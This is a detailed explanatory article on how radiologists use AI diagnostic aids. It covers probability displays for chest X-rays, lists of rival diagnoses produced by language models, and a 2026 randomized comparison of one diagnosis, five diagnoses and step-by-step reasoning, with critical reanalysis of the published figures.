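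None of the three studies had a group that saw only the most likely disease, so they do not establish that seeing 11 likelihoods helped readers more than seeing only the top one would have. Readers may have improved just by looking at the disease with the highest likelihood.

The averages also do not show whether readers disagreed with the network when it rated the wrong disease most likely. Every patient in the 1999 test had one of the 11 diseases, so coverage was 100%. In practice, some patients have a disease outside the 11, and the experiment did not test how readers would respond to the network's output for those patients.

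Later aids for these diseases often had a narrower task. *Computer-Aided Evaluation of Interstitial Lung Diseases* describes a Japanese system that gives a chest X-ray a single score between 0 and 1, the probability of fibrosis (scarring). In a test with 120 X-rays, it helped non-expert doctors recognise scarring disease. *Attention Mechanism-enhanced Deep Learning for the Differential Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a CT classifier that sorts patients into two groups with 87.2% accuracy. The paper also notes that AI research on interstitial lung disease remains relatively limited.

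Software can also show radiologists similar cases instead of likelihoods. Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep learning can improve the diagnostic accuracy of interstitial lung disease* reports that diagnosis improved when software retrieved similar CT images from a collection covering four interstitial lung diseases. Similar cases may also suggest several diagnoses, but the radiologist has to draw the conclusion from the images.

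### Rival diagnoses and separate findings

The 1999 test treated each patient as having exactly one of the 11 diseases, so any increase in the probability of one meant an equal decrease in the combined probability of the others. A reader who was sure of one diagnosis had therefore ruled out the other ten.

Software for chest X-rays, by contrast, usually gives each finding its own probability, as models that use the CheXpert dataset do. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released this dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients in *CheXpert*, for training and testing such software. Its labels cover 14 observations, each of which can be positive, negative or uncertain (*Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, 2019).

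A patient can have several chest X-ray findings at once, so a column of 14 probabilities gives 14 separate answers, each with a score, rather than 14 alternatives to choose between. Like marks on an image, the column can draw attention to a finding the radiologist has overlooked, but it offers no second choice if the model is wrong about a finding.

Twelve of the 14 observations are abnormalities of the chest. If each can be present or absent, there are 4,096 possible combinations. The display does not give a probability for any of them, and they can't be calculated from the separate percentages alone. If a model gives 45% for one finding and 40% for another, the chance that the patient has both could be anything from 0 to 40%.

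A single finding can also have several possible causes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an opacity, a pale area on the X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough would point to pus from pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely without a cough. For this reason, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, arranged 104 labels in a hierarchy. Under airspace opacity, it lists presumed causes such as pneumonia, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung).

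Each of these causes could explain the opacity on its own, although a patient can have more than one. A radiologist who sees 45% for edema and 40% for pneumonia cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they indicate one disease or both. A display of rival diagnoses avoids this ambiguity because only one entry can be right. Researchers have since tested such displays for skin lesions, with readers who were not radiologists, and language models now write lists of rival diagnoses for radiologists.

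### The Agarwal experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how showing a separate percentage for each finding affected 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's percentages, or with both. The AI was a version of the 2019 CheXpert model, which analyses only the X-ray. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present. Where relevant, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

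The researchers compared readings with and without the AI in three ways:

| Radiologists | Cases read by each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Different cases with and without the AI |
| 33 | 60 | The same cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | The same cases, first without the AI and then with it |

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. Their main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

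The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did take notice of it. Their answers did not come significantly closer to the experts', but seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

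The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves and got worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. When the AI's probability was within 20 percentage points of the experts', the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, so many radiologists evidently failed to reject these gross errors. Such errors were rare, affecting 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in which the AI was within 20 points. AI errors of the same size generally did more harm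 when the probability was too high than when it was too low.

The display may have made errors harder to catch because it gave only probabilities and did not show radiologists where on the X-ray to look for the supposed abnormality.

The AI may also have made radiologists more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up. In another analysis of the same data, *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel found that the odds of these recommendations were higher with AI than with clinical history alone.

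### How radiologists combined the AI's numbers with their own

Agarwal's team explained these results with a model of how radiologists revise a probability. The model uses odds, which are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. In simplified form, it is:

**log(odds with the AI) = b × evidence from the AI + d × log(odds without the AI)**

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's output if the finding is present divided by its probability if the finding is absent. A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to what they have already seen.

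In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26) and their own judgement nearly full weight (d = 0.87). Agarwal's team call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Outright distrust is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

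Underweighting good advice reduces its benefit, but it should not make anyone perform worse than they would without it. The losses came from a different mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so much of what the AI detects is already part of the radiologist's opinion. The radiologists revised their probabilities as if the AI's output were independent evidence, so they counted some information twice.

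An invented example shows how this can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. A finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist puts the chance at 50%, then sees the AI's estimate of 40%. If the AI has picked up everything the radiologist has, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 40%. But 40% is far above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence would multiply the odds by six, raising the estimate from 50% to 86%. With the weights from the experiment, and leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist's estimate rises to 61%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than the radiologist's.

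Suppose instead that the radiologist puts the chance at 30% and the AI gives 2%. With the same weights, the estimate falls only to 24%. The AI's number moves the radiologist in the right direction, but most of its benefit is lost.

Agarwal's team estimated how far the AI should have shifted each radiologist's judgment on each finding, after allowing for the overlap. They compared this with how far the AI would shift the judgment of someone who treated its output as independent evidence. The table covers the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI.

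| Correct shift, compared with the shift for independent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in radiologists' error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and at least as large | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Same direction but smaller | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Opposite direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Small losses in three quarters of the assessments offset a large improvement in the other quarter, so the average gain was close to zero.

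The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and other habits of thought could produce a similar pattern. But the model reproduced the losses in the middle of the AI's range, while a model with underweighting alone did not.

The model that best fit the radiologists' behavior also treated each finding separately, as if the AI's probability for one had no bearing on the others, even though many findings occur together or explain each other. This matches the display, which listed a separate answer for each finding. A list of rival diagnoses would force radiologists to compare the entries, so the experiment cannot show how they would use one.

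Double counting could still occur with rival diagnoses. If the radiologist and the software both favour a disease because of the same shadow, their agreement may make the radiologist too confident. The risk was greater with the Chicago network, because its information about the image came from radiologists.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases are best left to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. That calculation depends on a 2019 model and on radiologists who were new to it. More accurate software would more often give the confident, correct probabilities that helped radiologists. Radiologists might also learn to combine the information better, and the researchers found that many more patients would then benefit from having both the AI and a radiologist.

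### Which radiologists gained

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI assistance. Radiologists who made more errors without the AI did not reliably gain more either.

When Yu's team measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more from the AI than stronger ones. The link lost its statistical significance when the team measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Using the same cases for both can mislead because a radiologist who does unusually badly on them by chance will probably do better on the second reading, with or without help.

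Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists, 324 cases and 15 findings. He counted an answer as correct if the radiologist's probability fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Agarwal's team had found the radiologists' recommendations correct only about 70% of the time, but these concerned two broad findings, whereas Martin's 15 include some that few patients have, such as a shoulder fracture, where "absent" is nearly always right.

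Martin's main addition was a measure of calibration, which is how closely radiologists' confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 percentage points. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained more from the AI than others with the same calibration, and those with a smaller gap gained more than others with the same accuracy.

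The gain was 0.69 percentage points larger for each standard deviation by which a radiologist's accuracy was lower, and 0.49 points larger for each standard deviation by which their calibration was better. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7.

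When Martin left calibration out, the link with accuracy was only half as strong and not quite statistically significant. This implies that the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. They had less room to improve but were better at judging when they needed help, and these two tendencies partly offset each other. This may help explain why Yu's team found no reliable link with skill, although they also used fewer radiologists and different measures.

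The reanalysis does not change the small average gain, but it offers a possible reason why some radiologists gain more than others. To use advice well, radiologists need to know how reliable both their own judgement and the software are. The evidence for this is still thin. Martin's analysis was not preregistered, and it shows associations, not the effect of training radiologists to be better calibrated. The link with calibration was clear among the 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on a second reading, but not in either of the other two groups alone. The link was also no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration.

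## Lists of diagnoses from language models in radiology reader studies

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that produce text, and many also accept images. A radiologist can describe a scan in ordinary words, add the patient's age and symptoms, and ask for the most likely diagnoses. The model usually returns a ranked list. The Chicago network covered only 11 rival diagnoses, whereas an LLM can list any disease that appears in its training text.

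Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether these lists make radiologists more accurate. Most compared the same radiologists' accuracy with and without a list, which doesn't show whether a list is better than a single answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* addresses that question with a randomized comparison of formats.

### Why a list scores higher than one answer

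Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, gave ten LLMs the written findings from 4,293 brain MRI reports and brief clinical information, but no images. The models had to name the disease behind each abnormality, choosing from 15 brain diseases or "normal". The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got every diagnosis in a report right 87.1% of the time when asked for one diagnosis per abnormality, and 97.6% of the time when asked for three.

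The second figure is higher partly because the model could name three diseases for each abnormality and got full credit if any of them was right. A random guesser choosing among 16 categories would be right 1 time in 16 with one guess and 3 times in 16 with three different guesses.

The second and third places on the list added little for any one diagnosis. Wang's team gave each right diagnosis 1 point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The average was 0.960 when they counted only first place and 0.975 when they counted all three, which implies that the right diagnosis came first about 96% of the time and second or third about 3% of the time. But the average report had 2.3 diagnoses, and a report counted as correct only if the model got all of them right, so a small gain on each diagnosis became a large gain for whole reports.

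The task was also easier than a radiologist's. A radiologist had already found and described the abnormalities, and all brain tumours counted as one disease. The researchers had left out patients with an uncertain diagnosis, for whom radiologists are most likely to want a list.

A list adds much more when the diseases are harder to tell apart. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested two LLMs on 127 patients with 11 types of brain tumour, all confirmed from tissue samples. For each patient, the models received a slide of selected MRI images and an expert neuroradiologist's structured report of the findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answer was right in 50.4% of cases, and its list of three contained the right tumour in 85.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44.9% and 82.7%.

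Claude ranked the correct tumour second or third in about 35% of the cases, so a radiologist shown only its first answer would not have seen it.

### What readers gained

The earliest of the reader studies, which ran in May and June 2023, found no clear benefit. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024), six radiology residents diagnosed 40 X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and angiograms, first alone and then with GPT-4. The residents could type any question, but GPT-4 had no access to the images. They mostly asked for possible diagnoses, and in more than a fifth of the readings they did not use GPT-4 at all.

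Three studies from 2026 used newer models and included both trainees and more experienced readers. In the brain tumour study, five readers saw the slide of images and the patient's age and sex, and listed up to three diagnoses. They then saw Claude's three diagnoses and could revise their own.

Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues recruited 12 doctors to read 40 difficult brain MRI scans. According to their preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, each doctor described the main finding in writing and listed three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 suggested three diagnoses based on that description, and the doctor then revised the original list. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports the final results.

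The third study, by J. Song and colleagues, appeared in the American Journal of Roentgenology in May 2026. Ten readers each diagnosed 93 complex chest cases and described the key findings in their own words. Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from each description without seeing the images, according to OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026). The readers received this output in a second session.

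The table shows accuracy without and with the LLM. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Cases | Readers | First choice right | Right diagnosis among the reader's three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mixed scans (2024) | 6 radiology residents | 64.2% → 67.9% | 75.4% → 78.3% |
| 127 brain tumours (2026) | 3 trainees | 48.0% → 58.8% | 62.5% → 81.1% |
| 127 brain tumours (2026) | 2 neuroradiologists | 69.3% → 71.3% | 80.7% → 90.2% |
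| 40 brain MRI scans (2026) | 4 neurology or neurosurgery residents | – | 43.2% → 62.6% |
| 40 brain MRI scans (2026) | 4 radiology residents | – | 59.6% → 74.4% |
| 40 brain MRI scans (2026) | 4 neuroradiologists | – | 83.1% → 87.5% |
| 93 chest cases (2026) | 5 radiology residents | 56.8% → 65.2% | – |
| 93 chest cases (2026) | 5 thoracic radiologists | No significant change | – |

Less experienced readers made large and statistically significant gains in all three 2026 studies. The specialists' only significant gain was in the tumour study, where the two neuroradiologists included the right tumour among their three diagnoses more often. Neither gain in the 2024 study was significant.

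Wang's team also ran a reader study in which six radiologists diagnosed patients from 500 written reports, then repeated the task six weeks later with DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning. The share of reports they got completely right rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and the time per report fell from 61 to 53 seconds. The model gave three diagnoses for six conditions that are hard to tell apart, such as tumours and abscesses, and one for everything else. Because the radiologists saw both lists and single answers, their effects on the gain can't be separated.

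### Other possible reasons for the gains

In all of these studies, the readers diagnosed the same cases twice, first without the LLM and then with it, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. In the brain tumour and brain MRI studies, readers revised their answers after seeing the LLM's list. Siepmann's residents reread the cases between 0 and 18 days later, when they probably still remembered many of them. The six-week gap in Wang's study reduces this problem, although the radiologists may also have improved with practice. None of the studies had a control group that read the cases twice without an LLM, which would have shown how much a second look contributes.

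The scoring may also have exaggerated the benefit. Readers in the tumour study could give up to three diagnoses, and a wrong one did not lower their score. Readers who had thought of only one or two could add others from Claude's list and score higher without judging the images any better. The trainees gained 18.6 percentage points when any of their diagnoses could count, but 10.8 points under the stricter test of counting only the first. The neuroradiologists gained 9.5 and 2.0 points, respectively.

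In the tumour study, Claude had information that the readers lacked. The expert who wrote the structured reports had reviewed the full MRI examinations, while the readers saw only selected images. Song, Baek and their colleagues acknowledge that the reports may have hinted at the tumour type. Some of the LLM's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the expert, and the readers might have improved just as much if they had seen the reports.

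### From the model's list to the reader's choice

Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, recorded how often readers used a correct diagnosis that an LLM had suggested. Six radiology residents, averaging six months of neuroradiology experience, read 40 challenging brain MRI scans on which arrows marked the abnormality. They could use an ordinary internet search for half of the scans, and for the other half they used Perplexity, a search engine that answered their questions with GPT-4. They listed up to three diagnoses for each scan.

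The researchers had records of 113 readings with the LLM. Its responses included the right diagnosis in 73 of them, and the residents listed that diagnosis among their own three in 60 of those 73. In the 40 readings where the LLM's responses did not include the right diagnosis, the residents found it 10 times, probably through further searching.

These numbers fit the formula for team accuracy if success means having the right diagnosis among the resident's three. The LLM's responses contained the right diagnosis 65% of the time (c). Residents listed it 82% of the time when the LLM had named it (s) and 25% of the time when it had not (r), which gives an accuracy of 62%. If the residents had listed every correct diagnosis the LLM named, their accuracy would have been 73%. They had many suggestions to sort through, since the LLM named an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case.

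Readers more often fail to use a right suggestion when they have to commit to one diagnosis. In the tumour study, Claude's list contained the right tumour in 85.0% of cases, but trainees who had seen the list made the right first choice in only 58.8%. They therefore chose the right tumour in at most 69% of the cases where the list included it (58.8/85.0), and the neuroradiologists did so in at most 84%. The true figures are probably lower, because readers must sometimes have been right when the list was wrong.

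The trainees would also have included the right tumour more often if they had copied Claude's list (85.0%) than they did (81.1%), so they must have left out some of its correct suggestions. The neuroradiologists reached 90.2%, so they found some tumours missing from Claude's list and kept most of the correct ones on it. The trainees' first choices, however, were right more often with the list (58.8%) than without it (48.0%), and more often than Claude's first answers (50.4%), so they were not just accepting whatever Claude ranked first.

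Schramm's study shows a similar difference between novices and experts. With help from GPT-4.1, the neurology and neurosurgery residents had the right diagnosis among their three in 62.6% of cases. Lists that three LLMs made from these residents' descriptions contained it in 63.2% to 67.1%. The neuroradiologists had the right diagnosis in 83.1% of cases alone and 87.5% with GPT-4.1, while lists based on their descriptions contained it in at most 83.8%. The LLM could therefore add few diagnoses that the neuroradiologists had not already considered.

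Experts can also overlook a correct suggestion. In one case that AuntMinnie describes, GPT-4.1 correctly suggested progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a viral brain disease, to a neurosurgery resident and a neuroradiologist, but only the resident benefited. In another case, GPT-4.1 suggested the right tumour to a neuroradiologist, who did not benefit.

### Better descriptions produce better lists

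In these studies, the quality of the list often depended on the person using it. Neuroradiologists in Schramm's study wrote the most accurate and complete descriptions, and the LLMs made better lists from them. The residents without radiology training received the least accurate lists but still gained the most, because they had more room to improve.

In the chest study, Gemini 3.0 Pro was likewise more accurate with descriptions by thoracic radiologists (67.3%) than with descriptions by residents (60.4%). With Gemini's help, the residents reached 65.2%, higher than both their unaided accuracy and Gemini's accuracy with their descriptions, which suggests that they could reject some of its wrong suggestions.

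Like the Chicago network, an LLM that works from a reader's description can't correct for something the reader has overlooked. Giving the LLM the images would make it more independent of the reader, but may also make it less accurate. According to the medical education site Omnicuris, Gemini was right 52.7% of the time when it analysed the images directly and 63.9% when it worked from the readers' descriptions. A model that is better at interpreting images could change this result.

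### How residents misused the search tool

In the 2025 brain MRI study, residents had the right diagnosis among their three in 61.4% of readings with Perplexity and 46.5% with an ordinary internet search. Each resident saw each scan only once, so a second look can't explain the difference. But this comparison is with another aid, not unaided reading, and the residents could also use ordinary search to check Perplexity's suggestions.

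Kim and colleagues found several ways in which the residents had misled the LLM:

- **Wrong findings.** One resident described a malformation inside the brain as "extra-axial", meaning outside the brain tissue. Another asked about shrinkage of the whole brain when only one small structure, the caudate head, had shrunk.
- **Missing findings.** A resident left out the bubbly appearance of a rare tumour and got very unspecific suggestions.
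- **Irrelevant history.** Mentioning a recent head injury or an old kidney transplant drew the LLM towards diagnoses that had nothing to do with the abnormality.
- **Loaded terms.** The word "juxtacortical", which means next to the brain's outer layer, led the LLM to suggest multiple sclerosis because writers so often use it for that disease.

The residents gave the LLM inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases, not counting omissions. The LLM made false statements in 11.5% of cases, mostly about how a disease looks on a scan. It also returned pictures of the prime minister of India to a resident who had asked for sample images of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). Its answers cited an average of 13 sources, so checking everything was impractical.

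A short tutorial can prevent some of this misuse. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine residents with little neuroradiology experience read 30 brain MRI scans, ten with each of three methods. The residents' three diagnoses included the right one in 32.2% of readings with ordinary search, 44.8% with Perplexity and 62.5% with Perplexity after a ten-minute tutorial. The difference between ordinary search and Perplexity without the tutorial was not statistically significant.

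The tutorial taught residents to describe the location and appearance of the abnormality in detail and to leave out irrelevant history and loaded terms. It also included a template for requesting the three most likely diagnoses, ranked in a table with an explanation for each. Before the tutorial, 65% of the residents' queries were strings of keywords, like those used in an ordinary search engine, compared with fewer than 5% afterwards.

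The tutorial therefore changed both what the residents told the LLM and how it presented its answers, and the study can't separate the two effects. A ranked table of three may be easier to use than a long reply to a few keywords. The residents also always had the tutorial before their last session, after they had already practised with Perplexity. Even after the ten-minute tutorial, some struggled to describe the scans because they did not know enough about brain anatomy or the types of MRI image.

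### Following wrong suggestions

Wrong suggestions misled some readers, though less often than right ones helped. In Siepmann's study, residents using GPT-4 changed 12 of 240 readings from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In one case, a resident had correctly ranked focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign liver growth, first, then moved it to second after consulting GPT-4. A measure that accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in the top three would not count this as a loss.

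The LLM also raised the residents' confidence by about half a point on a five-point scale without making them much more accurate. The two most experienced residents' confidence stayed the same. If a list makes a radiologist surer of a wrong diagnosis, the radiologist may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

In Wang's study, the radiologists changed their diagnoses in about a quarter of the cases after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers. They were right to do so in 104 cases and wrong in 24. Diagnosis generally improved, except that junior radiologists did not get better at diagnosing subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistook it for a subdural haematoma, a collection of blood nearer the skull, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the junior radiologists relied too much on the model.

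An LLM's explanations of its suggestions may contribute to this problem. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from an LLM. Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. In one case, the LLM wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and gave a persuasive account of the CT scan, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. Expertise protected readers from accepting wrong suggestions more than confidence in their own judgement did.

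## The 2026 experiment comparing one diagnosis, five diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

Studies that compare a list of diagnoses with no list leave out the most obvious alternative, a single diagnosis, which an LLM can give just as easily. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026), Philipp Spitzer of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice: one diagnosis, five ranked diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the group that saw the reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI. The list group scored slightly lower than the single-diagnosis group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

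### Four groups and 20 cases

Spitzer's team recruited radiologists in the United States through a market research firm. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and 2 were duplicate entries, which left 101. They had 13.6 years of medical experience on average.

Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, giving 2,020 answers in all. The cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine's multiple-choice quiz, the Image Challenge. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists in the experiment typed their diagnoses, so the group without AI had no options to choose from. Three radiologists on the team had rated the difficulty of a larger pool of cases and left out those that were too easy or too hard.

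GPT-4 received the text and images of each case and wrote the advice.

| Group | Radiologists | Average length of the advice | Cases in which GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | First entry: 13 of 20. Anywhere in the list: 16 of 20 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 |

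One patient was a 59-year-old woman with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. She had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and many more in her liver. The single-diagnosis group read that she had metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The reasoning group read that she had metastatic ocular melanoma, and saw six points of evidence. The list group saw five diagnoses, none of them melanoma: metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour (an inflammation), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Each came with a sentence or two about how well it fitted the case.

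The list ranked the diseases but gave no probabilities, so a radiologist could not tell whether GPT-4 rated the first as much more likely than the second or only slightly more likely.

The cases are public, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of them. Spitzer's team prompted the model to continue the case descriptions from various points, and the results bore little resemblance to the originals, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorized them word for word. The team also points out that any overlap with the training data would matter less when comparing the AI formats with each other than when comparing them with the condition without AI.

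The published paper dates the experiment to November and December 2025. Those dates are probably wrong, because *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, a March 2025 preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, had already reported the same number of assessments and the same results. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 labelled February 2024, so the results describe how radiologists used advice from a model that is now obsolete.

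### Accuracy with each format

The table gives the differences in the share of cases that radiologists diagnosed correctly.

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five diagnoses against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Reasoning against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Reasoning against one diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
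| Reasoning against five diagnoses | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Radiologists shown the list scored 2.5 points lower than those shown a single diagnosis. The single-diagnosis group was the same size as the group without AI, so the interval for this difference should be about as wide as the interval for the difference between the list and no AI. It would run from roughly 9 points worse with the list to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no sign that five diagnoses are better than one, but it can't rule out a modest advantage. With this much variation between radiologists, an experiment would need about 350 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points.

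The three formats ranked similarly among generalists and specialists. When Spitzer's team counted only cases that matched a radiologist's own specialty, the gains over no AI were 13.0 points with step-by-step reasoning, 7.9 with one diagnosis and 3.7 with five. Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant.

In the survey afterwards, the radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, although they had been most accurate with one of them. A hospital that chose a display by asking its radiologists which they liked would therefore have learned little about accuracy.

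### Different formats, different diagnoses

Spitzer's team wrote a separate prompt for each format and used a setting that makes GPT-4's answers vary from one run to the next. The groups therefore saw different diagnoses as well as different formats, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of format. The first diagnosis in the list of five was right in two fewer cases than the single diagnosis. A radiologist who always copied it would have scored 65%, compared with 75% for always copying the single diagnosis.

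In three of the seven cases where the list's first entry was wrong, the second was right. The third, fourth and fifth entries were never right, so a list of two would have had the same coverage as the list of five. Because the single diagnosis happened to be right more often than the list's first entry, the list covered only one more case out of 20 than the single diagnosis did, which left very little room for the experiment to show the benefit of a list.

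Spitzer's team deliberately changed the prompts, because doctors who ask an LLM for a list will get different content as well as a different layout. The combined effect is the relevant one for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is less useful to a developer deciding how many of a model's ranked answers to display.

The team also tried to separate the two effects with a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a single diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with the list, and both differences were statistically significant. This suggests that the format itself had some effect, although a regression on 20 cases can't fully replace an experiment with matched content.

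### Following right and wrong advice

Spitzer's team measured adherence to GPT-4's diagnosis, grouping the cases by whether the diagnosis was correct and whether the explanation was correct. GPT-4 sometimes gave a correct explanation but the wrong diagnosis, or the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation.

| GPT-4's output | One diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
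| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

As the last two rows show, the list group followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the other groups, and correct advice somewhat less often. Spitzer's team describe this as automation bias.

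That reading calls for caution because only a few cases had wrong advice, and they were not necessarily the same cases in each group. The single diagnosis was wrong in five cases and the reasoning in four, so one unusually misleading case could change these percentages a great deal.

The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, after seeing the advice. Some of those counted as following a wrong diagnosis would have reached it alone. Finding out how many would require counting how often the group without AI gave the same wrong answers in those cases.

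Spitzer's team state that these percentages count only matches with the first diagnosis on the list, which was right in 13 cases and wrong in 7, but the figures do not fit those numbers. The list group gave 30 answers per case. Adherence of 75.0% is therefore possible only with an even number of cases (45 of 60 answers, for example), and 87.7% only with 10, 13 or 16 cases. No such pair adds up to 13. Ten cases at 87.7% and six at 75.0% do fit, and they add up to 16, the number of cases in which the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list.

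The percentages for wrong advice therefore probably cover the four cases in which all five diagnoses were wrong, and count a match with any of the five. If so, the comparison with the other groups is uneven, because a radiologist who misdiagnoses a case is far more likely to name one of five plausible diseases than one particular disease. Some of the gap between 80% and 30% would then appear even if nobody had looked at the list. Spitzer's team report that the two ways of scoring gave consistent results, so the list may well have misled people, but the effect is probably smaller than this gap.

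### Where the groups gained and lost

The same counting works for the other two groups, so we can apply the formula for team accuracy. The product c·s is the share of all cases in which a radiologist saw the right diagnosis and gave it.

| Format | Right diagnosis displayed (c) | Radiologist then gave it (s) | Both (c·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 66.7% |
| Five diagnoses | 80% | 83% | 66.3% |
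| Reasoning | 80% | 92% | 73.9% |

The list of five diagnoses included the correct answer in more cases than the single diagnosis did, but radiologists picked the correct answer from the list less reliably, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out.

In the last column, the gap between the reasoning and single-diagnosis groups is 7.2 points, which accounts for the entire difference in their accuracy. More than half of the gap is because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it wrote out its reasoning. About 3 points come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often.

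This does not fit well with the explanation Spitzer's team prefer, that reasoning helps radiologists spot and correct the LLM's errors. The reasoning group followed wrong advice about as often as the single-diagnosis group, but accepted correct advice more readily and received slightly more of it. If they had been checking each step, one would also expect faulty reasoning to put them off a correct diagnosis, but it did not.

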